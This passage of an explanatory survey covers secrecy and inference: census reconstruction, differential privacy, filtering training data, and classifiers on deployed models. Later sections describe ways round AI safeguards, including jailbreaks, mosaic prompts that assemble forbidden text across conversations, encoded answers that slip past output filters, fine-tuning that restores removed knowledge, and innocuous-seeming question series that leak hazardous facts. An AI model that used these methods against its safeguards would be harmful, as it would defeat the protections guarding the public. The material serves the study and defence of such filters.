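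Refusing to answer a counting question can also reveal protected information. Suppose a user asks how many of three patients have a certain illness. An answer of 0 or 3 would reveal whether each patient has it. If the auditor refuses only in those cases, the user can infer from a refusal that either all three patients have the illness or none do. A user who already knows whether one of them has it can then work out the other two.

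Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005), in *Simulatable auditing*, proposed that the auditor decide whether to refuse without looking at the true answer, using only the questions asked and the answers already given. The user knows these too, and so could have predicted the refusal and learns nothing from it. In the example with three numbers, some possible answers would reveal *c*, so the auditor refuses whatever the true answer is.

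This approach makes the auditor withhold some harmless answers, including the one where the larger of *a* and *b* is 9. It withholds no additional answers for totals of salaries with no known upper or lower limit. Whether a set of those totals determines someone's salary depends only on who is in each group, so the auditor never needed to look at the amounts. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* describes an alternative in which the auditor works out what each refusal reveals and accounts for it when judging later questions.

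### How much noise a database needs

A system can also answer every question but add a small error to each answer. In 2003, Dinur and Nissim worked out how large the errors must be to protect the records. They considered a database with one yes-or-no fact about each of *n* people, such as whether each has a certain illness. A questioner chooses any group and asks how many of its members have the illness, and the system adds an error to the count.

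Dinur and Nissim proved that if the errors in the answers are much smaller than the square root of *n*, the number of people in the database, a questioner can recover almost the entire database with a practical algorithm. For 10,000 people, the errors have to be roughly 100 to prevent this. Dinur and Nissim also showed that errors only slightly larger than the square root of *n* can protect the database.

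Small errors in the answers don't protect the records. Suppose someone's guess at the database is wrong about 400 of the 10,000 people. For a random half of the population, the count implied by the guess will typically differ from the true count by about 10, half the square root of 400. If the system's answers are always within 2 of the true count, a gap that large rules out the guess. One question may not reveal the mistake, but 10,000 random questions will almost certainly rule out every guess that is wrong about 400 people or more, so any remaining guess is at least 96% correct.

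The theorem assumes a questioner who can choose the groups and ask thousands of questions. Statistical agencies usually choose which tables to publish, so it was unclear whether their publications were vulnerable in practice.

### Rebuilding the 2010 US census

The US Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from its 2010 census. Many described single census blocks, its smallest geographic areas, some of which have only one resident. The bureau was much more cautious with individual records, releasing only a 10% sample that identified no area with fewer than 100,000 people. It assumed that tables were safer because they combined people's answers.

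Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*. Most of them worked at the bureau or had done so. Their reconstruction had four steps:

1. Take 34 of the 180 published sets of tables, covering sex, age, race and ethnicity.
2. Turn each published number into an equation about the unknown individual records. For example, a block may have exactly two White women aged 70 to 74.
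3. Use optimisation software to find a set of individual records that satisfies all the equations.
4. Calculate how much any other set of records that satisfies them could differ. If the answer is zero, the reconstruction is exact, and an attacker can prove this from the published tables alone.

One block in Alabama had 16 residents. No census table listed them individually, but only one set of 16 records fits all the tables. That set includes just one man aged 67 to 69, who is White and not Hispanic. A neighbour who knows that man's age therefore learns how the census recorded his race and ethnicity.

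The reconstruction was exact for 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, when ages over 21 are grouped into bands of a few years. Nationwide, at most 20.1% of records could differ from the bureau's file, and only in race or ethnicity. Abowd and colleagues had earlier used 32 sets of tables, which gave exact results for 82.9 million people. Adding the last two sets, both simple counts of people by race, raised this by 14.3 million.

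The file they rebuilt differed slightly from the original responses because the bureau had protected some households by swapping their records with those of similar households elsewhere before making the tables. An exact reconstruction could therefore be wrong about a particular person. To find out how often it was, Abowd and colleagues linked the rebuilt records to lists of names, using block, sex and age, and compared the inferred race and ethnicity with the confidential responses. One list came from commercial data bought around 2010. The other took everyone's identity, block, sex and age from the census itself to simulate a well-informed attacker.

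### The dispute over the census study

Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, disputed the project's earlier estimate that an attacker could re-identify 179 million people. Muralidhar argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables and that each assigns different identities, so the bureau's result depended on an arbitrary choice among them.

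The number of possible reconstructions is a poor measure of how much they differ. About 1.9 million inhabited blocks could not be solved exactly. If each had two solutions, the country would have 2 to the power of 1.9 million possible reconstructions, even though the two versions of a block might differ only in which of two neighbours is Hispanic. The fourth step answers Muralidhar's objection for the 97 million people in the exactly solved blocks. Elsewhere the objection is still partly valid, because an attacker cannot tell which records are right.

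Other critics pointed out that guessing the most common race and ethnicity in each person's block works about as well as the reconstruction. With the accurate list of names, the reconstruction gave the right race and ethnicity for 77.9% of the people it linked, while guessing was right for 76.6%. With the commercial list, guessing did better than the reconstruction, by 45.9% to 41.2%.

Abowd and colleagues accept these national figures but argue that they measure the wrong thing. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents identified as White in 2020, so anyone can infer that a particular resident is probably White. The inference would be just as strong if that person had never answered the census. Abowd and colleagues follow Dwork and Naor in counting a breach only when an attacker learns something because the person's own record was used to make the tables.

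They therefore looked at the 3.36 million people in the exactly solved blocks whose race and ethnicity differed from the block's most common and who were each the only person there of their sex and age band. The table shows how well an attacker with the accurate list would do against the published tables and against other ways of protecting the same responses.

| Method | People the attacker could link | Race and ethnicity correct |
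|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction from the published 2010 tables | 2.42 million | 95.2% |
| Reconstruction after swapping 5% of homes | 3.19 million | 97.4% |
| Reconstruction after swapping 50% of homes | 2.01 million | 77.9% |
| Reconstruction after the 2020 census's differential privacy | 0.67 million | 21.8% |
| Guessing in proportion to the block's population | 2.42 million | 20.2% |
| Guessing the block's most common answer | 2.42 million | 2.5% |

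The published tables exposed about 2.3 million people to an attacker with excellent data. The attack also worked with imperfect data, since an attacker using the commercial list was right about 560,000 of the 587,000 people linked.

The guessing methods ignore people's names, which are often a clue to ethnicity, so a method that used them would narrow the gap. Many people also don't regard their race as a secret. Abowd and colleagues reply that other census tables cover more sensitive matters, such as whether a child is adopted, but they did not try to reconstruct those. The critics are right that the huge national totals exaggerate the breach, but the study does show that tables can expose individuals almost as fully as the file they were made from.

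### Differential privacy and its budget

The 2020 census used differential privacy, which turns Dwork and Naor's promise about single records into a formula. Take two databases, *D* and *D*′, that differ only in one person's record. A randomised method *M* is *ε*-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible outputs,

P(*M*(*D*) is in *S*) ≤ *e*^*ε* × P(*M*(*D*′) is in *S*).

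The smaller *ε* is, the less the output can reveal about that person. At *ε* = 0.1, no output can be more than about 1.105 times as likely under one database as under the other.

A common way to do this is to add random noise in proportion to the most one person can change the answer. One person can change a count by at most 1, so at *ε* = 0.1 the average error is 1/0.1, or 10. An error of 10 hardly matters in a count of 50,000 but makes a count of 3 meaningless.

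Protecting the lawyer's salary requires much more noise. Suppose the system treats any salary above 200,000 as 200,000. One person can then change a total by up to 200,000, and the average error at *ε* = 0.1 is 2 million. That is only 0.4% of the total in a company whose 10,000 staff earn 500 million, but it is four times the true total in the branch office. Subtracting one noisy answer from another therefore reveals almost nothing about the lawyer, but the noise also makes the office's total useless.

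Noise alone would not protect the records against repeated questions. If a user asked the same question 20 times and the system drew new noise each time, averaging the answers would cut the typical error by a factor of about 4.5. The system therefore tracks the total *ε* of its answers against a budget. The *ε* values add up, so 20 answers at 0.1 each use 2 of the budget, and together they can shift the odds by a factor of at most *e*², or about 7.4.

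If a reader knows every other record and thinks there is a 10% chance that the lawyer earns 70,000 and a 90% chance that she or he earns 60,000, the odds of the higher salary are 1 to 9. After all 20 answers, the odds can be at most 7.4 to 9, a probability of about 45%, so the reader may become much more suspicious but cannot be sure. For long series of answers, there are tighter rules under which the total grows more slowly, but with a tiny chance of exceeding the limit.

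All users have to share one budget, for the same reason that an auditor has to keep one record for everybody. When the budget runs out, the system stops answering new questions. If the designer fixes in advance how much of the budget each question uses, the refusal depends only on what users have asked, so it reveals nothing about the records. An agency can also use the whole budget to publish a fixed set of tables, which anyone can then read and combine as often as they like with no further loss of privacy.

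Differential privacy's guarantee does not require the publisher to list what readers already know, and it also holds against authorised users. Dwork writes in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* that people usually blame a loss of privacy on poor control over who gets information and how they use it, whereas differential privacy addresses what statistics can reveal even when those controls work perfectly.

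Adding noise makes statistics less accurate, and in the US this has become a political dispute. In June 2026, Wang reported in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* that a new order bans the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from using noise to protect their statistics. According to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026), the ban covers both differential privacy and swapping. Critics argue that these methods distort the data so much that they become unusable. The Census Bureau added noise to the detailed 2020 figures used to draw voting districts, but not to the state totals that determine seats in Congress.

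Without noise, the bureau has to publish less detail or accept more risk. Its officials conceded in August that the ban will make some data impossible to publish, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*. The last redistricting data without noise came from the 1980 census. Georgetown Center for Children and Families notes that those data had much less detail on race, ethnicity and geography, and no breakdown by voting age.

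### When the secret is not one person's record

Differential privacy works for statistics about large populations because the person asking wants to know about the group, and the secret belongs to one member of it. Noise large enough to hide one person barely changes the total. When a company wants to hide its upcoming sale, the secret is a single fact rather than one record among many, so any noise that hides it also ruins every answer that depends on it.

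A fact about an institution also usually affects more than one record. Suppose news of the sale has affected 50 documents in a company archive, and a differentially private system treats each document as one record. An answer with *ε* = 0.1 limits what a reader can learn from any one document. For a fact that changes all 50, the limit is 50 × 0.1 = 5, so the reader's odds that the fact is true can shift by a factor of up to about 148. The designer could treat all 50 documents as one record, but would first have to find them, which is the problem Brown and colleagues described with the Panama Papers.

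Differential privacy doesn't keep know-how secret, because it protects individual records while deliberately letting readers learn general facts, such as the make-up of Lincoln County. If a thousand chemists record the same reaction in their notebooks, removing any one notebook changes almost nothing, so a differentially private summary can describe the reaction accurately while protecting each chemist's privacy. Glukhov and colleagues have adapted the idea of a limit on leakage to language models, but someone first has to specify which conclusions the limit should cover.

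For documents, a designer can use a simpler rule that depends on what each reader has already seen. In 1989, Brewer and Nash described the "Chinese Wall", an access rule modelled on how financial firms handle conflicts of interest. A consultant at a firm that advises several banks and oil companies may at first open any client's file. After the consultant opens one bank's file, the system refuses access to competing banks' files, but the consultant can still open one oil company's file.

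The same rule could protect the two-share example. If the designer lists shares A and B as conflicting, an employee may read either one but not both. Both shares remain available, whereas the keystone principle would withhold one from everyone. But the rule fails if two employees tell each other what they read, or if someone finds the second share outside the system. It also requires someone to recognise in advance which documents conflict. This is harder when a company monitors an AI user's past requests, because users can phrase related questions however they like.

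## Removing material from a model's training data

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. A developer can screen that collection beforehand and delete documents or passages about a private or dangerous subject, hoping that the model cannot disclose information it was never trained on. This appeals most to developers who publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the developer's input and output filters, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

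### Screening the text

Pretraining collections contain hundreds of millions of documents, so software has to do the screening. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a filter to remove specialised biology that is fairly harmless but can stand in for dangerous knowledge in tests. It has two stages:

1. A language model draws up a list of terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Software keeps every document that contains fewer than two of them, which was about 92% of the pretraining collection.
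2. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, reads the rest and decides which to delete.

The classifier added less than 1% to the compute used for training. Both stages evaluate each document separately, so this is a span-level filter in which each span is a whole document.

Deleting individual tokens instead of whole documents can save useful text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) uses medicine as a harmless test topic and finds that models can learn from short stretches of text within a document. To remove those stretches, a filter that deletes whole documents also has to discard a lot of harmless text.

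Classifiers also miss documents. *DETER* (2026) removes 20% of a web collection to keep medical knowledge out of a model, then uses the most medical part of the deleted text to push the model away from the subject during pretraining. This suppression step doesn't use the medical documents that the classifier missed, which remain in the ordinary training text. It can counteract them only if its effect spreads to text it did not use.

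### Naming a hidden city from distances

A better classifier would miss fewer documents that state a fact, but the remaining documents may still imply it. If two documents each contain part of a secret, and neither part reveals the secret alone, a filter that checks documents one at a time keeps both, and the model trains on both.

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) used harmless puzzles to test whether a model can combine such clues. In one puzzle, they gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos meaningless names such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, by training it further on a small, specialised set of examples. These gave only the distances and compass directions between the five places and known cities. One example gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km.

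That distance places City 50337 somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A distance from a second city usually narrows this to the two points where the circles cross, and a third distance determines which is correct. Treutlein and colleagues made the puzzle harder by using only known cities at least 2,000 km away and adding small errors to the distances, so that the model could not match them to figures it had memorised. They trained the model on 5,045 examples for each hidden city, using each example once. They then asked it about the cities without putting any examples in the prompt or letting it write out its reasoning.

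Across ten fine-tuned copies, GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time. When asked to choose a common local food from a list that included foods from neighbouring countries, it gave the right one an average probability of 57%. Its estimates of distances to faraway cities were off by 283 km on average, but it did worse on cities within 2,000 km, which the training examples had left out.

In other puzzles, each example revealed much less. Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned models on the results of single coin flips. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time with 90% confidence. The models rarely gave the exact bias, but their probabilities favored the correct answer often enough to correctly classify 22 of 24 copies of GPT-3.5 and all 8 copies of the stronger GPT-4 by their coin's bias. Another puzzle gave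 only whether the sum of several hidden bits was odd or even, which is the XOR operation from the two-share example. GPT-3.5 assigned 80% probability to the correct value of each bit, compared with 50% for guessing.

The models also failed often. GPT-3.5 could state simple arithmetic rules such as *x* + 14 after seeing only inputs and outputs, but it struggled with more complex ones. It did poorly, though better than guessing, when the examples mixed two rules without naming either. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the models of 2024 were unlikely to piece together dangerous knowledge this way. Each of their training sets also contained thousands of clues to the same few answers, whereas real clues are scattered among irrelevant documents. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four puzzles the researchers gave to both.

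Later work found the same kind of inference in other settings. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which models fine-tuned only to choose risky options then called themselves risky. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies whether a model can use facts from earlier in its training to explain later examples. Neither result shows how well a current model could recover a fact that a developer had deleted from its pretraining text.

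However, current models have less need to make the inference during training, because they can reason at length before answering, and many can run code or search the web. Such a model could probably calculate where City 50337 is if its prompt included a few of the distances. So if a filter leaves the separate clues in the training text, the model can still recall and combine them when a user asks.

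### Deleting every statement of a fact

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, took a small model pretrained on English, trained it further on Persian, and tested whether it could give facts in Persian that it had learned in English. They used 500 real facts, such as that Albert Einstein died in Princeton. To stop the model from learning these facts from the Persian text, they deleted sentences from that text. In one version, they deleted every sentence that mentioned both a fact's subject and its answer, such as Einstein and Princeton. In another, they deleted every sentence that mentioned the subject at all.

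A filter that deleted only sentences containing both names removed 0.61% of the Persian text and left evidence of the facts behind. For example, such a filter would keep the passage "Einstein left Europe in 1933. He spent the rest of his life in Princeton," because neither sentence contains both "Einstein" and "Princeton." After Oji and colleagues deleted every mention of the subjects, the model could no longer give most of the facts in Persian, even though it knew them in English.

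Oji and colleagues also found that a model can pick the right answer to a multiple-choice question without knowing the fact. For example, it may associate a Persian name with Iranian cities, which is enough if the other options are cities elsewhere. They therefore used wrong options from the same region to test whether the model knew the fact. When the goal is to protect a secret, however, a good guess from associations still counts as leakage.

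A model can sometimes predict a fact even after the developer deletes its only source from the training data. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles and compared it with one retrained without certain articles. They looked at facts that, as far as their software could tell, appeared in only one article. The retrained model lost some of these, which the paper calls unique facts. For others, it still rated the right answer as more likely than the average of several plausible wrong ones. The paper calls these inferred facts because a model can work them out from shared knowledge or a closely related article, but the test was lenient, so some may be lucky guesses.

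Ghosal and colleagues were developing a way to remove an article without retraining. Their model stores what is specific to each article in a small group of artificial neurons that the developer can switch off. Switching off an article's neurons gave much the same results as retraining, so it also left the inferred facts in place. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) applies a similar idea to a whole subject by confining a small model's knowledge of biology to one part of the model and removing that part.

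### What *Deep Ignorance* achieved

The best evidence for filtering comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. Their strongest filter deleted every document that a keyword list flagged, without using a classifier. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in the final stage.

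O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect of filtering with a public set of multiple-choice biology questions, on which always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. To fix this, they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. On the multiple-choice version, filtering lowered scores, though by less than circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's processing of dangerous text.

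O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering the training data did not reduce unrelated abilities, as measured by tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. They trained the filtered models on as many tokens as the unfiltered one, repeating a little text to make up for the deletions. They caution that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests don't detect.

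O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had targeted. The models withstood this, and they resisted tampering better than the alternatives in all but one test. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, because the knowledge is still in the model. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, one such safeguard, but it did not raise the filtered models' biology scores.

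The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, so the computing power needed would not stop a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues think the shortage of good training text might stop one. The harmless question set and its documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous text could be harder to obtain.

Supplying the missing facts in the prompt was much easier. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the model may add little, because someone who can find the right passage could simply read it. That is less reassuring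 when the answer depends on connecting many passages, because this is where a model saves the most work. A company that runs the model on its own servers could make use of the same weakness by keeping sensitive facts in a separate database and opening it only to trusted users.

The chance-level scores suggest that these models did not infer the deleted facts from the remaining text. But the keyword filter removed almost any document that used the subject's vocabulary, so it would have removed many of the indirect clues along with the direct statements. The models were also small, and O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the original questions. A more capable model might infer more from the same text.

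False text can also raise a model's score on such tests. O'Brien and colleagues added documents with deliberately false biology, expecting them to further suppress the models' knowledge of the subject. Fine-tuning on this text often raised the filtered models' scores instead. The researchers suspect that it made the models familiar enough with biological concepts to exploit shortcuts in the questions.

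### Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro

Filtering had a smaller effect on a model about 400 times as large. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from its training data. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the removal. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

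According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot did not set out to teach the model to hack. Moonshot traced the skill to security content in the model's general training text and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and training rewards success. It removed both but kept the general programming tasks. A model passed a test task if it succeeded within three attempts.

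The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks. But the model still scored 47.7 points higher than K3, which is about five-sixths of the 57.2-point improvement it would have shown without the removal.

General programming skill may be enough to pass the test. Maier reports that the model receives the program's source code and a short hint, much as O'Brien and colleagues' models received an abstract. A model that understands code well could work out the rest. If so, the filter had no separate body of hacking knowledge to remove.

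Alternatively, the model may have inferred security knowledge from the remaining text. Ordinary programming text is full of error reports and corrections, and each shows one way software can fail. Thousands of them could teach a model about software weaknesses in general, even if none discusses an attack. If so, a broader filter might lower the score much further.

But much of the security knowledge may never have been removed. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more training added. Filtering the added training data would not erase what K3 had already learned, and more training on programming could have helped the model use it.

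An experiment could separate these explanations by training four models from scratch:

- **Model A** trains on everything.
- **Model B** trains without any text or tasks about security.
- **Model C** also loses the indirect evidence, such as reports and corrections of flaws that an attacker could use. Other programming text replaces it.
- **Model D** trains on the same text as B, except that the developer replaces a random selection of other programming text, equal in amount to what C loses.

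Model D is a control like one Oji and colleagues used to separate the effect of losing particular facts from the effect of losing text. The developer would check that B, C and D are equally good at ordinary programming, then give all four models the hacking test and a separate set of questions about security facts.

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Programming skill is enough | B, C and D score about as well as A on the hacking test, even if they know fewer security facts |
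| The model rebuilds the knowledge from indirect evidence | C scores well below B and D on both tests |
| K3.1 Pro kept what K3 had learned | B scores far below A, by much more than Moonshot's 9.5 points |

The results could be mixed, since more than one explanation may be partly right. Training four models of Kimi's size would also be very expensive. Smaller models might be worse at rebuilding knowledge, so a negative result from them might not hold for larger ones.

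### Which knowledge filtering can remove

Filtering works best on isolated facts that few documents state or imply, such as a password or a whistleblower's name that appears in a single news article. Once the developer deletes the documents that state such a fact, the model has nothing to infer it from. The filter may not have to be perfect, because if it catches 98 of the 100 documents that state a fact, the model has only two to learn from. Oji and colleagues cite evidence from 2023 that even large models struggle to recall facts about rarely mentioned subjects. A developer should still test for the fact afterwards, since a model can sometimes memorise text that appears only a few times in its training data.

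A specialised field with its own vocabulary is harder to remove, but *Deep Ignorance* shows that a developer can remove one by deleting harmless documents along with the dangerous ones. The protection ends once someone gives the model the missing text.

Filtering cannot remove a conclusion that follows from ordinary expertise unless it removes the expertise too. If a competent chemist could work something out from textbooks, a developer would have to remove the textbooks from the training data to keep a capable model from doing the same, and the model would then be of little use to chemistry students. Moonshot faced this choice with programming and kept the general coding tasks.

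## Filtering the prompts and answers of a deployed model

A developer that leaves general expertise in the training data, as Moonshot did with programming, can still try to control what users get out of the model. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can put an input filter on users' prompts and an output filter on the model's answers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, classifies such filters as system-level safeguards because they don't change the model's parameters. They supplement the model's training to refuse dangerous requests.

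### What each filter reads

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the filters that Anthropic developed for its Claude models. The developer first writes a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to permit and restrict. A constitution about chemical weapons, for example, permits explanations of high-school chemistry and restricts advice on acquiring controlled chemicals. A language model then writes example prompts and answers for each category. It also translates and paraphrases them, and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards). The developer then trains two classifiers on all these examples.

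The input classifier reads the whole prompt before the model answers. It can detect a forbidden question, but it has to predict the model's reply. Sharma and colleagues also trained it to block prompts that ask for an encoded answer, since nobody could interpret such an answer without the prompt.

The output classifier reads only the answer, not the prompt, as the model writes it. After every token, it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. The user has already read everything before that point, so the classifier has to learn to predict from the start of an answer whether the complete answer will be harmful.

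*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's summary of its work, reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. The refusal rate on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and computing costs rose by 23.7%.

Anthropic then invited the public to attack the system for a week. Some 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. Four of them succeeded, all on the last two days, and one used a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every question in a field.

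A filter protects only the traffic that passes through it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, used those platforms.

### Assembling a forbidden text

A filter that checks all traffic and judges each answer correctly can still fail. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes "mosaic prompts", in which a user who knows how the parts of a forbidden text fit together asks for each part in a separate conversation. Suppose a music publisher's assistant may quote any single line of a song but never the full lyrics. A user could still collect the full lyrics of a 40-line song by asking for a different line in each of 40 conversations,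 because each answer is permitted.

The same paper proves that a user can also defeat a filter by disguising a single text. The proof assumes that the model will encode its answer in any reversible code the user describes, and that the filter must block any coded version of a forbidden text that the user can decode. If the filter has no information about which codes the user has, it must permit every output or block every output, because any harmless-looking sentence could be a forbidden one in code. This closely resembles the two-share example, with the code as one share and the answer as the other. The proof covers the worst case. In practice, models make mistakes with complicated codes, and an input filter may detect the instructions for using one.

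In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025) prove under cryptographic assumptions that for some models, no filter with less computing power than the model it guards can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. The filter can't do the long calculation that the model uses to uncover the request hidden in the prompt. The proof shows that such models can exist, but it doesn't show that any company has deployed one.

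### Measuring what a reader infers

The user who collects song lyrics wants a particular text. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov et al., 2024) calls this kind of attacker a security adversary. The attack succeeds if the model produces a forbidden text and fails otherwise. Most jailbreaks fit this description, including those that split a request over several messages, since they still end in an answer that an output filter could recognise.

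An inferential adversary wants to know a forbidden fact and doesn't care how the model words its answers. Success is a matter of degree: how strongly the person believes the right answer afterwards, compared with before. Glukhov and colleagues measure it as

leakage = *p*(after) × ln(*p*(after) / *p*(before)),

where *p* is the probability that the person gives to the correct answer and ln is the natural logarithm.

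The logarithm depends only on the ratio of the two beliefs, so it is the same for a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 as for a rise from 0.1 to 0.9. But someone who is 0.9% sure of a secret still knows almost nothing. Multiplying the logarithm by the belief after the rise gives a leakage of 0.02 for the small rise and 1.98 for the large one.

Suppose a company plans to buy one of four firms and its internal assistant must not reveal which. An employee who has no idea which firm it is gives each a probability of 0.25. The employee then asks four ordinary questions, and each answer makes the right firm seem a little more likely.

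| Subject of the question | Belief before | Belief after | Leakage of this answer | Leakage since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the finance team has travelled | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Which languages the lawyers need translated | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Which software the IT staff are studying | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| Where the company is looking for offices | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 1.15 |

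If the filter blocks any answer that leaks more than 0.25, all four answers pass, but the employee ends up 90% sure of the secret, with a total leakage of 1.15.

The four answers' scores add up to only 0.76 because the formula weights each logarithm by the employee's belief at that point, and the employee was still unsure during the early answers. The logarithms themselves add up exactly, since multiplying the four ratios gives the overall ratio of 3.6, but the overall leakage gives all four the final weight of 0.9. With that weight, the first answer would score 0.30 instead of 0.12. A clue therefore scores low when the reader receives it, even if it later proves essential.

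A filter that measured from the start would refuse the second answer because it takes the total to 0.35. Under a limit of 0.25, the employee's belief could rise to about 0.44 at most. But the filter can't directly measure the employee's belief, so it would need a simulated reader with realistic background knowledge and a record of what the employee had already asked. The refusal could also be a clue, as it can be when an auditor refuses a question about a database.

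### The 2024 experiment

Glukhov and colleagues tested whether a language model could act as an inferential adversary. The attacking models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the model they queried had 70 billion. All were much weaker than the leading models of 2026.

The researchers used a public multiple-choice test that serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, and kept the 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions that a safety classifier flagged as unsafe to ask. They used the same classifier to filter both the larger model's prompts and its answers. The attackers could send two rounds of three questions, each meant to look harmless, and then used the replies to choose an option on the test. For comparison, the same attackers tried an automated jailbreak that repeatedly rewrites a prompt until it gets past the filter.

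| Attacker | Biology, separate questions | Biology, jailbreak | Chemistry, separate questions | Chemistry, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Llama 8B | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.16 |

The numbers are average leakage. On one question with four options, an attacker who starts by guessing and reaches a leakage of 0.95 is about 81% sure of the right answer. Separate questions leaked more than the jailbreak in every comparison, although the difference for Mistral in chemistry could be chance. They also triggered the filters less often, between 0.03 and 0.34 times per attack on average, compared with 0.13 to 2.07 times for the jailbreak.

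Glukhov and colleagues suggest that the jailbreak did worse because its prompt had to both get past the filter and get a clear answer to a question the filter was built to stop, and these aims conflict. An attacker who asks separate questions learns something from each reply and never has to ask the forbidden question.

The experiment shows that an attacker can gain information while the filters work as designed. It is much weaker evidence of real danger, because choosing among four options is far easier than working out an answer from scratch, and someone who knows the answer to an exam question may still be unable to use it.

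### A limit over many answers

If a filter holds the leakage of every single answer to at most *ε*, it would be useful to know how much *k* answers can leak together. Glukhov and colleagues prove a bound for filters that treat each question afresh, since a user can always open a new conversation:

total leakage ≤ *kε* + *d*(2) + *d*(3) + … + *d*(*k*).

Here *d*(*j*) is the dependence between answer *j* and the answers before it, given the secret. It measures how much someone who already knows the secret could learn about answer *j* from the earlier answers. If the answers are related only through the secret, every *d* is zero and the total is at most *kε*.

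The two-share example shows why the bound needs this term. Neither share leaks anything on its own, so *kε* is zero. But someone who knows the secret bit and sees share A can work out share B exactly. If the secret is equally likely to be 0 or 1, this dependence amounts to one bit, the same amount the two shares reveal together.

In the acquisition example, the total of 1.15 is higher than *kε*, which is 4 × 0.25 = 1. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits average leakage over all the answers the assistant might give. The table follows one run in which every answer happened to help the employee.

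A filter can also meet a limit on average leakage while sometimes revealing the whole secret. To show that a filter can meet such a limit, Glukhov and colleagues propose one that passes the model's answer with a fixed probability and otherwise returns nothing. The probability is *ε* divided by the most that any single answer could leak. For the acquisition, the worst answer names the firm, which raises the employee's belief from 0.25 to 1 and leaks 1.39. With *ε* = 0.25, the filter passes answers 18% of the time, so it meets its limit even if it lets the assistant name the firm in almost one in five attempts.

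To keep the total below 0.25 over 20 questions, the designer has to reduce *ε* to 0.0125, and the filter then passes fewer than 1% of answers. An employee who asks for the name 20 times still has about a 17% chance of getting it. Staff who ask about anything else the filter covers also get a reply less than 1% of the time. Glukhov and colleagues prove that this filter reduces the model's usefulness in exactly that proportion.

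A more discriminating filter could do better, but a second theorem limits all of them. The proof divides what an honest user can learn from an answer into three parts:

- what the answer reveals about the forbidden conclusion, which is at most *ε*
- what it reveals about permitted conclusions to the attacker's question, for example that the company will not buy some other firm
- whatever the honest user would still want to know even after learning the secret.

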